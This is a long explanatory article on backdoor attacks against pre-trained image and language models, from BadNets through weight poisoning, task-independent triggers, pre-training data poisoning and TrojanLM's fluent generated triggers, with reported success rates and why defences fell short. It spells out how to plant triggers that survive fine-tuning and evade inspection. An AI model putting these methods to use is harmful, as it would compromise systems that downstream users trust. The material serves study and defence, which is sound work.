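# Backdoor attacks on pre-trained neural networks, and why no reliable defence existed in 2021

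## What a backdoored network is and what its user can check

A backdoor in a neural network is a deliberately hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, a sentence, a writing style or a small pattern in an image. On all other inputs the network works normally. Some papers call a backdoor a "trojan". People who build on a network that somebody else trained inherit its backdoors, usually without noticing. By 2021 researchers had proposed many defences, and a common verdict was that none was reliable. How far that verdict was right, and how far it still holds in late 2026, depends largely on what a person who downloads a network can check.

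### Weights, pre-training and fine-tuning

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by a table of fixed numbers, adds some further fixed numbers and puts the result through a simple non-linear function $\phi$:

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_i$ stands for the activations of layer $i$, the numbers that the network computes while it processes one input. The numbers $w_i$ and $b_i$ stay the same for every input, and people usually call all of them the network's weights (strictly, the $b_i$ are "biases"). A training program, rather than a person, sets them by adjusting them over many passes through a set of examples until the outputs are close to the right answers. A user downloads mostly this list of numbers, often millions or billions of them, plus some code to run them. Even if the network answers "speed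 limit" whenever there is a yellow sticker, a reviewer who opens the file will find no line that states this rule.

Training a large network from scratch costs more than most people can afford. *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which a well-resourced company such as Google or OpenAI pre-trains a network on broad data and shares it for others to adapt. One of the paper's examples is CLIP, a pair of networks for matching images with text, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

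Users adapt the network by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own, much smaller set of examples for their task, called the downstream task. With a language model such as BERT, the user adds an output layer for the task and then trains all the weights. With an image network, users often freeze the downloaded weights and train only one or a few new layers on top, which leaves any backdoor in the frozen weights intact. Jia and colleagues call a security flaw in a pre-trained model a single point of failure, because anything built on the model can inherit the flaw.

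Not all publishers are large companies. *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that many specialised language models, such as biomedical ones, come from third parties whose identity nobody can verify. It also warns that a team with a working system will be tempted to install the next version of its language model without examining it closely.

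### BadNets

The standard first example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They took a small network that classifies handwritten digits, added copies of some training images with one bright pixel in the corner and a wrong label to the training set, and retrained the network. They did this for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a wrong one. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell slightly. The network failed to give the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of digits with the bright pixel.

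Their second case was a detector for US road signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The backdoored networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on the sticker. Gu and colleagues also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On clean images, the yellow-square network had an average accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor.

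Those averages don't show the drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% in the honest network to 82.9% in the yellow-square network and 76.3% in the bomb network. Comparison with the honest network would reveal this drop, but the user doesn't have that network, and a weak score on one class of sign looks like an ordinary defect.

Gu and colleagues then tested whether the backdoor survives a change of task. They took a backdoored network trained on US signs, froze its convolutional layers (the earlier layers, which pick out visual features) and retrained the remaining layers on pictures of Swedish signs without stickers. The Swedish signs fall into five classes, compared with three for the US signs.

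| Network adapted to Swedish signs | Accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy, stickered signs |
|---|---|---|
| From the honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From the backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| From a strengthened backdoored network | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The backdoor survived in a weaker form. Gu and colleagues measured a loss of accuracy, about 13 points, rather than whether the network gave a wrong label chosen by the attacker. The better-known 25% drop in their abstract comes from a strengthened version, in which they amplified the neurons that respond to the sticker before handing the network over. It seems to be the difference between 70.2% and 45.1%. The set-up also favoured the attacker, because the user froze the layers that contained the sticker detector. The experiment didn't test the harder question of whether a backdoor lasts when the user goes on to train all the weights.

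### Who can plant a backdoor, and whether anyone has

An attacker can plant a backdoor in several ways. One is to slip poisoned examples into data that an honest developer then trains on. For pre-training data, 250 documents can be enough, according to a study by Anthropic and two British institutes reported by Nolan (2025). An attacker can also train a backdoored model and publish it under their own name, or edit the weights of a good model and republish it, perhaps as an improved version.

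An attacker who trains the network has the most freedom. Gu and colleagues allow this attacker to change the data, change the training settings or set the weights directly. The resulting network, with weights $\Theta^{adv}$, must meet only two conditions. Its accuracy on the user's private test set must reach $a^*$, the lowest the user will accept, and its output must differ from that of an honestly trained network on every input that contains the trigger. These conditions hardly conflict, because only the second concerns inputs with the trigger, and a large network has ample capacity to meet both.

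In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Digital Trends, following The Register, reports that she first fine-tuned a model to swap JavaScript coding conventions even when explicitly instructed not to, which worked fairly easily. She then used ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make a model reliably write code with a vulnerability that let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

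Assodigitale's *Ricercatrice dimostra quanto sia facile avvelenare i modelli AI open-weight*, an Italian summary of the same reporting, quotes her calling the result "a proper backdoor". It may not be one in the strict sense, because neither account describes a trigger in her experiment. If the model wrote vulnerable code on every request, a careful code review would have a fair chance of catching it. A trigger would remove that chance, and adding one would probably not have cost her much more.

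Attackers have put malicious files on model-sharing sites, but hiding code in a file is a different attack from planting a backdoor in a model's weights. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security firm JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, the best-known of these sites. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code from poisoning its weights. Malicious code is hidden in the model file or its metadata and can run as soon as somebody loads the file, so ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against it. A backdoor in the weights involves no foreign code, so a malware scanner cannot detect it.

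As of late 2026 there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a malicious backdoor in the weights of a model in real use. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* claims that weight backdoors have been found in the wild, but its example is PoisonGPT, which was a security company's demonstration. The lack of confirmed cases is only slightly reassuring, because a working backdoor produces no symptoms until its trigger arrives and few users have looked for one. The possible damage has also grown, because models now take actions as well as classify inputs. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can hijack coding agents and lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine.

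### What clean tests and signatures establish

The user of a downloaded model has the weights and, normally, a few clean examples of the downstream task, but not the training data, the trigger or the attacker's intended output. Often the user also has no trusted copy of the same model. If a trusted base model exists, the user can compare the weights with it.

The obvious check is to run the network on the clean examples and count the right answers. If it gets 9,400 out of 10,000 right, that is good evidence that it will get about 94% right on further inputs of the same kind. It is no evidence about inputs that contain a trigger, because the test included none. Testing on 100,000 clean examples would estimate the accuracy on clean inputs more precisely, but would still provide no evidence about inputs with a trigger.

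A user testing the network would find the trigger only by chance. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take nearly 4,000 years. The trigger might also be a whole sentence or a writing style instead of a short phrase.

A user can also check where the file came from. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. A digital signature ties the hash to a publisher's identity. In 2017, Gu and colleagues looked at how people used these tools on the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pre-trained image networks. They found 22 model pages with no hash. For one well-known network, the published hash did not match the file, probably because its author had forgotten to update it. That page had 49 stars and 24 comments, but none of the comments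 mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues recommended that repositories require signatures.

People still disagree about how much this would solve. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), published shortly before Paxton-Fear's experiment became news, argues that nobody has tools that reliably detect tampering or backdoors in models, and calls for independent auditors and provenance standards. In reply, flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so users who accept only files whose hash matches the original release never use the poisoned copy.

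This proposal helps against impostors, which are a real threat: Ratna Security lists a 2026 InfoWorld report on a malicious Hugging Face model that posed as an OpenAI release and reached 244,000 downloads. But it doesn't help someone who deliberately chooses a fine-tuned version because it is cheaper or better at medicine. Nor does it help when an honest publisher has trained on poisoned data and signs the backdoored model in good faith. A signature establishes who published a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the weights were clean when it was signed. The blog's more ambitious proposal is to retrain the model from data of attested origin, which requires open data and, for a large model, a budget that the typical downloader doesn't have.

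### The measures

Backdoor research reports a few numbers, two of which describe the attack. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the model handles correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. For example, if the attacker wants stop signs with a sticker to be read as speed-limit signs, and the model classifies 930 of 1,000 that way, the rate is 93%.

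A detector's true positive rate is the share of triggered inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. A detector that flags 95 of 100 triggered inputs and 50 of 1,000 clean ones has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%.

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

A classifier's output has an entropy of 1 bit if it gives two labels 50% each, and about 0.08 bits if it gives them 99% and 1%. Defenders look at entropy because a trigger tends to force one output. In Microsoft's example, a language model is asked for a poem about joy. It could begin the poem in many ways, so entropy is high. If a trigger in the request makes the model answer with one fixed sentence, entropy drops sharply.

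Perplexity applies to text. It is a language model's measure of how unexpected a passage is, and for $n$ words (in practice, words or pieces of words) with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ in their context it equals

$$\left(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n\right)^{-1/n}$$

A ten-word sentence in which each word has a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. If one word is replaced with a word that has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to about 47. A strange word that an attacker has inserted into a normal sentence therefore tends to stand out, but a trigger written in fluent prose may not.

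### What would count as reliable

By 2021 researchers recognised three families of defence. One cleans the training data. Another inspects the model, usually before anyone uses it, and may try to repair it. The third leaves the model unchanged and looks for inputs that contain the trigger while the model is running.

Cleaning the training data can make sense for a developer. The poisoned set in BadNets contained pictures of stop signs with stickers, labelled "speed limit", which a person or program checking the set might have found. A user who receives only the weights can't do this. Checking their own fine-tuning data doesn't help, because that data is clean, and a malicious trainer asked for the original training data could leave out the poisoned part. The user can therefore check only the model and its inputs. Open weights are an advantage, as flyingpenguin stresses, because a user who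 reaches a model only through a company's interface can't inspect its internals.

A reliable defence would have to work without knowing the trigger. In Microsoft's strict version of this condition, useful detection may assume nothing about the trigger or the behaviour it causes. A method that needs a sample of triggered inputs or a list of suspicious words leaves most of the problem unsolved.

It would also have to raise very few false alarms, because triggered inputs are rare. The detector above catches 95% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If a service receives 100,000 messages a day and ten are triggered, the detector will catch nine or ten of those but also stop about 5,000 clean messages, and most operators would soon switch it off.

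A defence that changes the model must keep it useful. Erasing all the weights and retraining on trusted data would certainly remove the backdoor, but it would also remove everything the user downloaded the model for. Real repairs are less drastic, and any evaluation of them should include how much they reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

The hardest condition for a defence to meet is withstanding an attacker who knows the user will run it. An attacker who controls the training can add the defence's test to the training objective and adjust the weights until the backdoored network passes. Researchers can't establish whether a defence withstands this by testing it only against attackers who made no effort to hide. Antivirus software doesn't meet this condition either, but it is still sensible to use because antivirus companies collect malware by the million and update their products against it.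 Defenders against weight backdoors have almost no real attacks to collect, so they mostly test on backdoors that researchers planted.

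## How a backdoor is planted in a pre-trained model and survives fine-tuning

A backdoor in a pre-trained language model can be lost when a user fine-tunes the model. The user normally trains all the weights, and nothing in the user's data reinforces the hidden behaviour. Neural networks tend to lose what they learned earlier when they train on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and this can remove a backdoor too. Gu and colleagues avoided the problem by freezing part of their road-sign network.

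The attacker has an advantage, though, because the user's examples rarely contain the trigger, so fine-tuning rarely trains the model against the backdoor directly. The backdoor weakens mainly as a side effect of weight changes that serve the user's task. Fine-tuning is also brief compared with pre-training, and it usually changes the weights only a little because the user wants to keep most of what the model already does well.

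### Planning for the user's training

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, wrote the attacker's task as a problem with two levels. Let $\theta$ be the published weights and $\mathrm{FT}(\theta)$ the weights after the user has fine-tuned them. Let $\mathcal{L}_P$ be the attacker's loss, a number that is low when the network gives the attacker's label to triggered inputs. The attacker looks for

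$$\theta_P = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_P(\mathrm{FT}(\theta))$$

The inner level is the user's fine-tuning, which the attacker doesn't control, and the outer level is the attacker's choice of starting weights. The attacker needs the network to respond to the trigger as intended after fine-tuning, whether or not it does so at release. As with BadNets, the network must also stay accurate on clean inputs.

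Solving this exactly would mean repeating the whole fine-tuning for every small change to the starting weights. Kurita and colleagues instead looked at what a single step of the user's training does to the backdoor. If the user takes a step of size $\eta$ (the learning rate) to reduce the loss on their own task, $\mathcal{L}_{FT}$, the attacker's loss changes by approximately

$$-\eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}_P \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{FT}$$

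Each gradient $\nabla$ is the direction in which changing the weights raises its loss fastest. The user's fine-tuning step strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, and undoes part of it if they point in opposing directions. The method therefore adds a penalty to the attacker's loss whenever the directions conflict, which pushes the search towards weights where ordinary fine-tuning will not damage the backdoor.

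Kurita and colleagues also changed the trigger's word embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word when it enters the network. They replaced it with an average of the embeddings of words that strongly suggest the attacker's label, such as "great" and "amazing" for a positive review. The rest of the network then processes a meaningless string like "cf" much as it would strong praise. Because such strings are rare, fine-tuning hardly alters their embeddings.

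They tested this on BERT with three tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive, detecting toxic posts and filtering spam. In some tests the attacker had the user's own training data, and in others only a public dataset for a similar task. The table compares the full method with plain poisoning, which trains on triggered examples without accounting for the user's later fine-tuning. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the score on clean inputs. The clean score is accuracy for reviews and macro F1 for the other two tasks. Macro F1 is measured out of 100 and gives both classes equal weight.

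| Task and attacker's data | Honest model, clean score | Plain poisoning | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, user's own data | 92.9 | 100% / 91.5 | 100% / 92.3 |
| Reviews, IMDb data | 92.9 | 14.5% / 83.1 | 100% / 92.2 |
| Toxic posts, user's own data | 80.2 | 99.2% / 78.3 | 100% / 79.3 |
| Toxic posts, Jigsaw data | 80.2 | 74.2% / 81.2 | 96.7% / 80.7 |
| Spam, user's own data | 99.0 | 97.1% / 41.0 | 57.8% / 98.8 |
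| Spam, Ling-Spam data | 99.0 | 97.3% / 41.0 | 60.5% / 68.8 |

The attack on film reviews hardly needs the extra techniques, since plain poisoning also reached 100% when the attacker used Yelp or Amazon reviews and failed only with IMDb. Spam was much harder, probably because spam messages contain so many obvious signs of spam that a few odd words can't outweigh them. With only Ling-Spam data, the attack would also have been easy to notice, because the filter scored 68.8 instead of 99.0.

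The trigger can be a real name instead of gibberish. Kurita and colleagues also used the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia. When they added such names to negative test reviews, the fine-tuned model rated every review as positive, yet it was 92% accurate on reviews without a trigger. A company could use this to improve its own ratings, and ordinary reviews that mention its name would activate the backdoor without further work by the attacker.

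The attack is sensitive to the learning rate. When the user's learning rate was two and a half times higher, the success rate on reviews fell from 100% to 65%. Combining the higher rate with smaller batches (fewer examples per training step) lowered it to 63.1%, even though the attacker had the user's own data. Under these conditions, plain poisoning succeeded 39.5% of the time and the gradient penalty alone 50.5%, so both of the paper's techniques helped. Toxicity detection was less affected, with success rates between 81.7% and 100%.

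Kurita and colleagues suggest that training at a learning rate close to the point of instability could be an effective countermeasure. But the harsher settings also reduced the accuracy of a model without the backdoor from 92.9% to 90.9% on reviews, and the backdoor still worked about half the time or more.

### Poisoning the earlier layers

According to *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021), a higher learning rate does so much damage because fine-tuning overwrites the layers that hold the backdoor. Earlier attacks calculated their loss from the output of the last layer, so poisoning changed mainly the upper layers of the network (standard BERT has twelve layers). Fine-tuning also changes mainly the upper layers, because the early ones do general work that most tasks share.

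Li and colleagues attached the same small classifier to the output of every layer during poisoning and trained each layer to produce the attacker's label when the trigger was present. They then fine-tuned at five times the learning rate that Kurita and colleagues had used by default. On short film reviews, with the user's own data, the layerwise backdoor succeeded 56.5% of the time, compared with 18.0% for Kurita's gradient penalty and 12.0% for plain poisoning. A model without a backdoor gave the attacker's label to 8.9% of the same inputs by mistake.

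Li and colleagues also read a prediction from each layer of the fine-tuned network. The early layers still responded strongly to the trigger, and the effect weakened only in the top few. This supports the explanation fairly well, though the practical gain varied a lot. On long IMDb reviews, when the attacker had only short reviews to work with, their attack succeeded 15.0% of the time, against 11.5% for the gradient penalty. On one spam dataset, the gradient penalty did slightly better, at 85.2% against 81.2%. They ran Kurita's method without the changed embeddings, which they considered an unfair advantage, so the comparison understates what the full method could do.

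Layerwise poisoning costs some accuracy as well. The poisoned model classified 89.5% of clean short reviews correctly, three points fewer than the honest one.

In the same paper, Li and colleagues made the trigger harder to find by training the network to respond only to a pair of strings and to ignore each string alone. Kurita and colleagues had proposed a simple check, in which a defender inserts every word of the vocabulary into sample texts and looks for rare words that flip the label unusually often. To find a pair this way with a vocabulary of 30,000 entries, a defender would have to try about 900 million ordered pairs. The pairs survived fine-tuning about as well as single strings on reviews, and better on spam.

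### Backdoors for tasks the attacker has never seen

Kurita's and Li's attackers need to know roughly what task the user will choose. That is a serious restriction, because thousands of people may adapt one popular model, each for a different purpose. In 2021 several groups removed this restriction by tying the trigger to something inside the pre-trained network that exists before anyone has chosen a task, rather than to a label.

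When BERT classifies a text, it places a special marker at the start and computes a vector for that marker, which has 768 numbers in the standard version. This vector summarises the whole text and is the only input to the output layer that the user adds. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) introduced NeuBA (neuron-level backdoor attack), which trains the network to produce one fixed vector whenever the input contains the trigger and to behave as usual otherwise. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) used the same principle in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*. They trained the poisoned network to match a frozen copy of the original on clean text, which is why tests on clean text reveal so little.

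A small example shows why this works for any task. Suppose the vector has only two numbers, $(h_1, h_2)$, and a user trains an output layer to recognise positive reviews. It computes the score

$$s = 2h_1 - 3h_2 + 0.5$$

and answers "positive" if $s$ is above zero. The attacker has tied the trigger to the vector $(1, 1)$.

| Input | Vector | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic review | (0.9, −0.4) | 3.5 | positive |
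| Hostile review | (−0.6, 0.7) | −2.8 | negative |
| Enthusiastic review with trigger | (1, 1) | −0.5 | negative |
| Hostile review with trigger | (1, 1) | −0.5 | negative |

When a review contains the trigger, the output layer receives the same two numbers whatever else the review contains, so it always gives the same answer. Another user might train a spam filter on the same network, with the score $1.5h_1 + 0.5h_2 - 1$. Every message with the trigger then scores 1 and counts as spam. The numbers that the users trained themselves determine the labels "negative" and "spam", so the attacker does not choose them.

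An attacker usually wants a particular answer, and can get more control by planting several triggers with different vectors. If a second trigger produces $(-1, -1)$, the review score becomes 1.5 and the answer is "positive", so the attacker has a trigger for each label. Opposite vectors give opposite answers unless the constant at the end of the formula outweighs the rest. Shen and colleagues chose their vectors partly for this reason. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes the attacker sending test inputs to the finished system to find out which answer each trigger gives. This requires some access to the system.

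Fine-tuning all the weights will move the vector away from $(1, 1)$, but triggered inputs will still all get the same answer as long as they land close together on one side of the line between the classes.

### How well the task-independent attacks work

Zhang and colleagues tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on film reviews, toxic posts and spam. They also tested two image networks on sorting waste, telling cats from dogs and telling two traffic signs apart. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was between 91.9% and 100% for the language models and 100% in every image test. On clean inputs, the backdoored models scored within half a point of models without a backdoor.

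These rates count only the best of six triggers for each label, which makes the attack look more effective. Shen and colleagues downloaded the backdoored BERT that the NeuBA team had released and measured each trigger separately. One symbol had a success rate of 98.7%, but the other five ranged from 6.5% to 29.8%, and the average for all six was 31.0%. The six triggers in Shen's own model averaged 78.3%. The comparison comes from the inventors of a competing method, but both sets of figures can be right. An attacker with access to the system can try all six symbols and keep the ones that work, so the best trigger's success rate is a fair measure of the danger, though not of how reliably the backdoors are planted.

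Shen and colleagues mostly counted how many times the trigger had to appear in a text before the label flipped, because one appearance can dominate a tweet but may get lost in a long email. In one test they poisoned BERT using film reviews and fine-tuned it on nine datasets. For abusive tweets, their triggers needed 1.14 appearances on average, compared with 6.27 for those planted by Kurita's method. A fixed vector should tolerate this kind of mismatch between film reviews and abusive tweets. Long spam emails were again the hardest case, needing five or six appearances for Shen's method and about nine for Kurita's, and a nonsense word repeated nine times in an email is fairly conspicuous.

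The method also worked on XLNet, BART, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ALBERT, all popular language models at the time. When a task has more than two classes, the attacker may not have a trigger for the class they want. On two tasks with four classes, eight triggers covered 90% and 95% of the classes on average. On a task with nine classes, eight triggers covered 67.8% and sixteen covered 82%. When Shen and colleagues attacked a model that marks names of people and places in a text, the share of names it found correctly fell from 98.47% to almost zero. They also uploaded a model to Hugging Face, openly labelled as backdoored, and the company confirmed that the threat was serious.

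To locate the backdoor, they swapped parts between a poisoned BERT and a clean one. Poisoned layers with clean word embeddings still produced the attacker's vector, but clean layers with poisoned embeddings did not. Restoring the embeddings from a trusted copy would therefore not help against this attack, though it should weaken one that relies on Kurita's changed embeddings.

*BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) took a cruder approach. BERT learns language by guessing hidden words. The attacker adds a trigger to some of the training sentences and replaces the right answers with random words, so the network learns to produce poor internal vectors whenever the trigger appears. The attacker does not choose which wrong answer will result, so *UOR* (2023) distinguishes BadPre, which mainly disrupts a model, from NeuBA and Shen's attack, which can make a model predict particular labels.

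Chen and colleagues tested the attack on ten tasks. Accuracy on triggered film reviews fell from 92% to 51%, and on a task with three classes it fell from 84% to 33%, which is about what guessing would achieve. The score for answering questions about a passage fell less, from 75 to 61 points, when the trigger was in the first part of the input. On clean inputs, scores fell by less than 1% on most tasks and by 7.7% at worst.

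A disrupted model can behave much like one that always gives the same answer. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the triggered model was right 31.6% of the time and never when the correct answer was "yes", as one would expect if it always answered "no". The corruption has to be severe, however. When Chen and colleagues replaced the hidden word with its opposite instead of a random word, the backdoor didn't carry over to the downstream tasks at all. They suspect this is because opposites fit the same sentences, so the network learned little new from the wrong answers.

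### The image counterpart

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) attacks image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector. The user adds a classifier that labels the picture from this vector. The attacker picks a task and a class in advance, for example stop signs, and collects at least one picture of that class. The poisoned encoder gives any picture with the trigger nearly the same vector as the stop-sign picture, so a classifier that recognises stop signs will usually label the triggered picture as one.

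Unlike NeuBA, this attack gives the attacker a chosen label without trial and error afterwards, but the attacker has to guess the user's task. The user's training is also less likely to remove the backdoor, because users often freeze the encoder's weights. With CLIP they may not train anything, since it can match a picture directly to a written description of each class.

In one test, Jia and colleagues poisoned an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR10, a set of small images of animals and vehicles, and built a traffic-sign classifier on that encoder. The attack success rate was 99%. In most tests, accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most one percentage point. They also report high success rates with Google's ImageNet encoder and with CLIP, so the attack isn't confined to small laboratory networks.

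### Where planting fails

The amount of fine-tuning data is the clearest limit on a backdoor's survival. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned one poisoned BERT on between 1,000 and 512,000 product reviews. Most triggers kept their strength with smaller datasets, started to weaken at 128,000 reviews and no longer worked at 512,000. Training for 25 rounds on the same data weakened the triggers only a little before their strength levelled off. New information, rather than longer training, seems to remove the backdoor. Few users can take advantage of this, because most of the classification datasets Shen and colleagues found on Hugging Face had fewer than 100,000 examples.

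Raising the learning rate is easier, and it also sharply reduced NeuBA's success on BERT, but it had less effect on the image network VGGNet. Image networks with batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations during training, were also harder to attack. In these networks, all six triggers produced the same label on the waste and traffic-sign tasks, so the attacker could force only one of the two answers.

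The evidence on triggers that occur in the user's own data is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that such triggers did much worse, with an average success rate below 20% on spam. Shen and colleagues expected the same but found that even "the", which occurred 40,124 times in the user's training reviews, still worked, although "great" and "bad" had largely lost their effect. They guess that training on reviews changes how the network treats words that express an opinion but has little effect on how it treats "the". This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the spam triggers weakened, and nobody seems to have tested the two accounts against each other.

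None of this gives the user much of a defence. A typical user has a few thousand examples and trains with the recommended settings, the conditions in which the attacks work best. A user who trains harder can't check whether the backdoor is gone without knowing the trigger. Deliberate cleaning, such as pruning neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, is more likely to remove a backdoor than fine-tuning, which does so only by accident. What helped defenders most in 2021 was that triggers like "cf" look odd in a sentence, but attackers soon replaced them with fluent text.

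### Poisoned text instead of poisoned weights

All the attackers above control the training or edit the weights. An attacker can instead slip poisoned text into an honest developer's pre-training data.

Earlier research assumed that the attacker had to control a percentage of the training text, which would make large models safer because their training sets are so big. Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They pre-trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). An attack needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents across all these model and training set sizes.

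Nolan's figure of 250 documents comes from this study. If each document had 1,000 tokens, 250 of them would make up about 0.004% of the smallest training set and 0.0001% of the largest. An attacker who needed a fixed percentage would have to write 43 times as many documents for the largest set as for the smallest. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues varied the ratio of poisoned to clean text and the order in which the poisoned documents appeared. They found the same pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning data instead.

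The result means that a large training set is a poor reason for confidence, but it doesn't show how dangerous such backdoors are in practice. The largest model in the study is small by the standards of late 2026, and the number of documents needed to plant one hidden behaviour may not be enough for a more complicated one. The attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters. An attacker who supplies only text can't do what Kurita and Li did and adjust the weights to withstand later training, so the backdoor has to survive the developer's fine-tuning, and then the user's, without that help.

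## How triggers in text were made to fit their context

### Why text differs from images

An attacker can hide a trigger in an image by changing many pixels slightly, because nobody notices a pixel that is 1% brighter. Words don't allow such small changes. An attacker can replace "good" with "fine", but can't move it 1% of the way towards "fine". A reader could therefore see almost any change that activates a backdoor in a language model, and people read many of the reviews, posts and emails that these models process.

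An ordinary word looks innocent as a trigger, but it will also activate the backdoor by accident. If one message in 100 contains the word, a service that receives 100,000 messages a day will activate the backdoor about 1,000 times daily, and somebody will probably investigate. A rare string such as "cf" avoids this problem but looks out of place. Attackers wanted a trigger that almost never occurs by chance and still reads normally.

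### From "cf" to whole sentences

One early approach used a fixed sentence as the trigger. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that the first study devoted to text backdoors, by Dai and colleagues in 2019, inserted "I watched this 3D movie" at random places in film reviews. Each word is ordinary, but the exact sequence hardly ever occurs by chance.

A fixed trigger sentence is fluent on its own but often interrupts the text around it. Qi and colleagues mixed 40 triggered sentences with 160 normal ones from film reviews and asked people which ones a machine had altered. They scored the answers by F1, out of 100, which is high only if people catch most of the altered sentences and rarely flag normal ones. People scored 72.5 when the trigger was a rare word and 86.8 when it was a fixed sentence, so the sentence was easier to spot. *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues,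 2021) reports a similar test in which the scores were almost equal, at 85.4 for rare words and 83.3 for the sentence. Other early triggers, such as swapped letters and changed verb tenses, added no text but introduced grammatical errors.

### How TrojanLM writes a trigger

Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the inventors of NeuBA) presented the TrojanLM attack in *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*. TrojanLM also inserts a sentence, but generates a new one for each passage.

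The attacker chooses one or more ordinary words, called seed words, and a rule for combining them. With the rule "and", the backdoor should activate only if both words are present, and with "xor", only if exactly one is. If two unrelated words each occur in one message in 100, they will occur together in about one in 10,000, so with "and" the service in the example above would see ten accidental activations a day instead of 1,000.

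The attacker also needs a generator that can work these words into a suitable sentence. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, which makes it hard to guarantee that a chosen word will appear later in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues further trained GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on two million pairs of neighbouring sentences from web pages. The generator learned to write one sentence of each pair from the other sentence and a few of the missing sentence's words. During an attack, it receives a sentence from the target passage and the chosen words. Because its only context is one neighbouring sentence, it can match the immediate topic but not the argument of the whole passage.

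In the paper's main example, the passage mentions that scientists don't know how common eye damage is after a solar eclipse, and the seed words are "frozen" and "forest". The generator added a sentence that describes an eclipse as frozen light that falls over a forest, chills the air and leaves dark clouds behind. Without this sentence, the completion discussed eye damage and solar storms. When the sentence was included, the completion opened with an insult to the reader and then returned to measuring the damage from eclipses.

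The added sentence is on topic but nonsensical. In another example, about American football, a quarterback says that nothing will be clear until "we see the potato in the uniform". Sentences like these might pass a quick look or a filter for strange words, but probably not a careful reading.

The "and" rule required extra training data. When Zhang and colleagues trained the network only on clean text and passages with both seed words, either word alone often activated the backdoor. They therefore added passages that contained just one seed word, along with the correct answer. In toxicity detection with the language model XLNet, this raised accuracy on passages with one seed word from 20–36% to at least 98%. Requiring both words gives the same protection against word-by-word searches as Li and colleagues' pairs of nonsense strings.

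The "xor" rule worked less well. In toxicity detection, between 86% and 94% of triggered comments received the attacker's label. But when the attacker wanted toxic comments to pass as harmless, the model correctly classified fewer than half of the comments that should not have activated the backdoor. In question answering, the attack success rate was only 41% to 49%. The rule also brings back the risk of accidental activation, since either word alone is enough.

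To help the backdoor survive fine-tuning, the attacker trains the language model with a stand-in for the user's output layer attached. Only clean examples update the stand-in, as in the user's own training, while both clean and triggered examples update the language model. The attacker then discards the stand-in and publishes the language model.

### How well TrojanLM works

Zhang and colleagues tested text completion with 800 triggered and 800 clean prompts. At least 94% of the triggered prompts produced toxic text when the user had trained only the added parts (partial tuning), and between 73.7% and 79.8% did when the user had trained all the weights (full tuning). Clean prompts produced toxic text at most 4.2% of the time after partial tuning and 0.5% after full tuning. A classifier identified the toxic text, and people largely agreed with its labels in a check of 40 completions.

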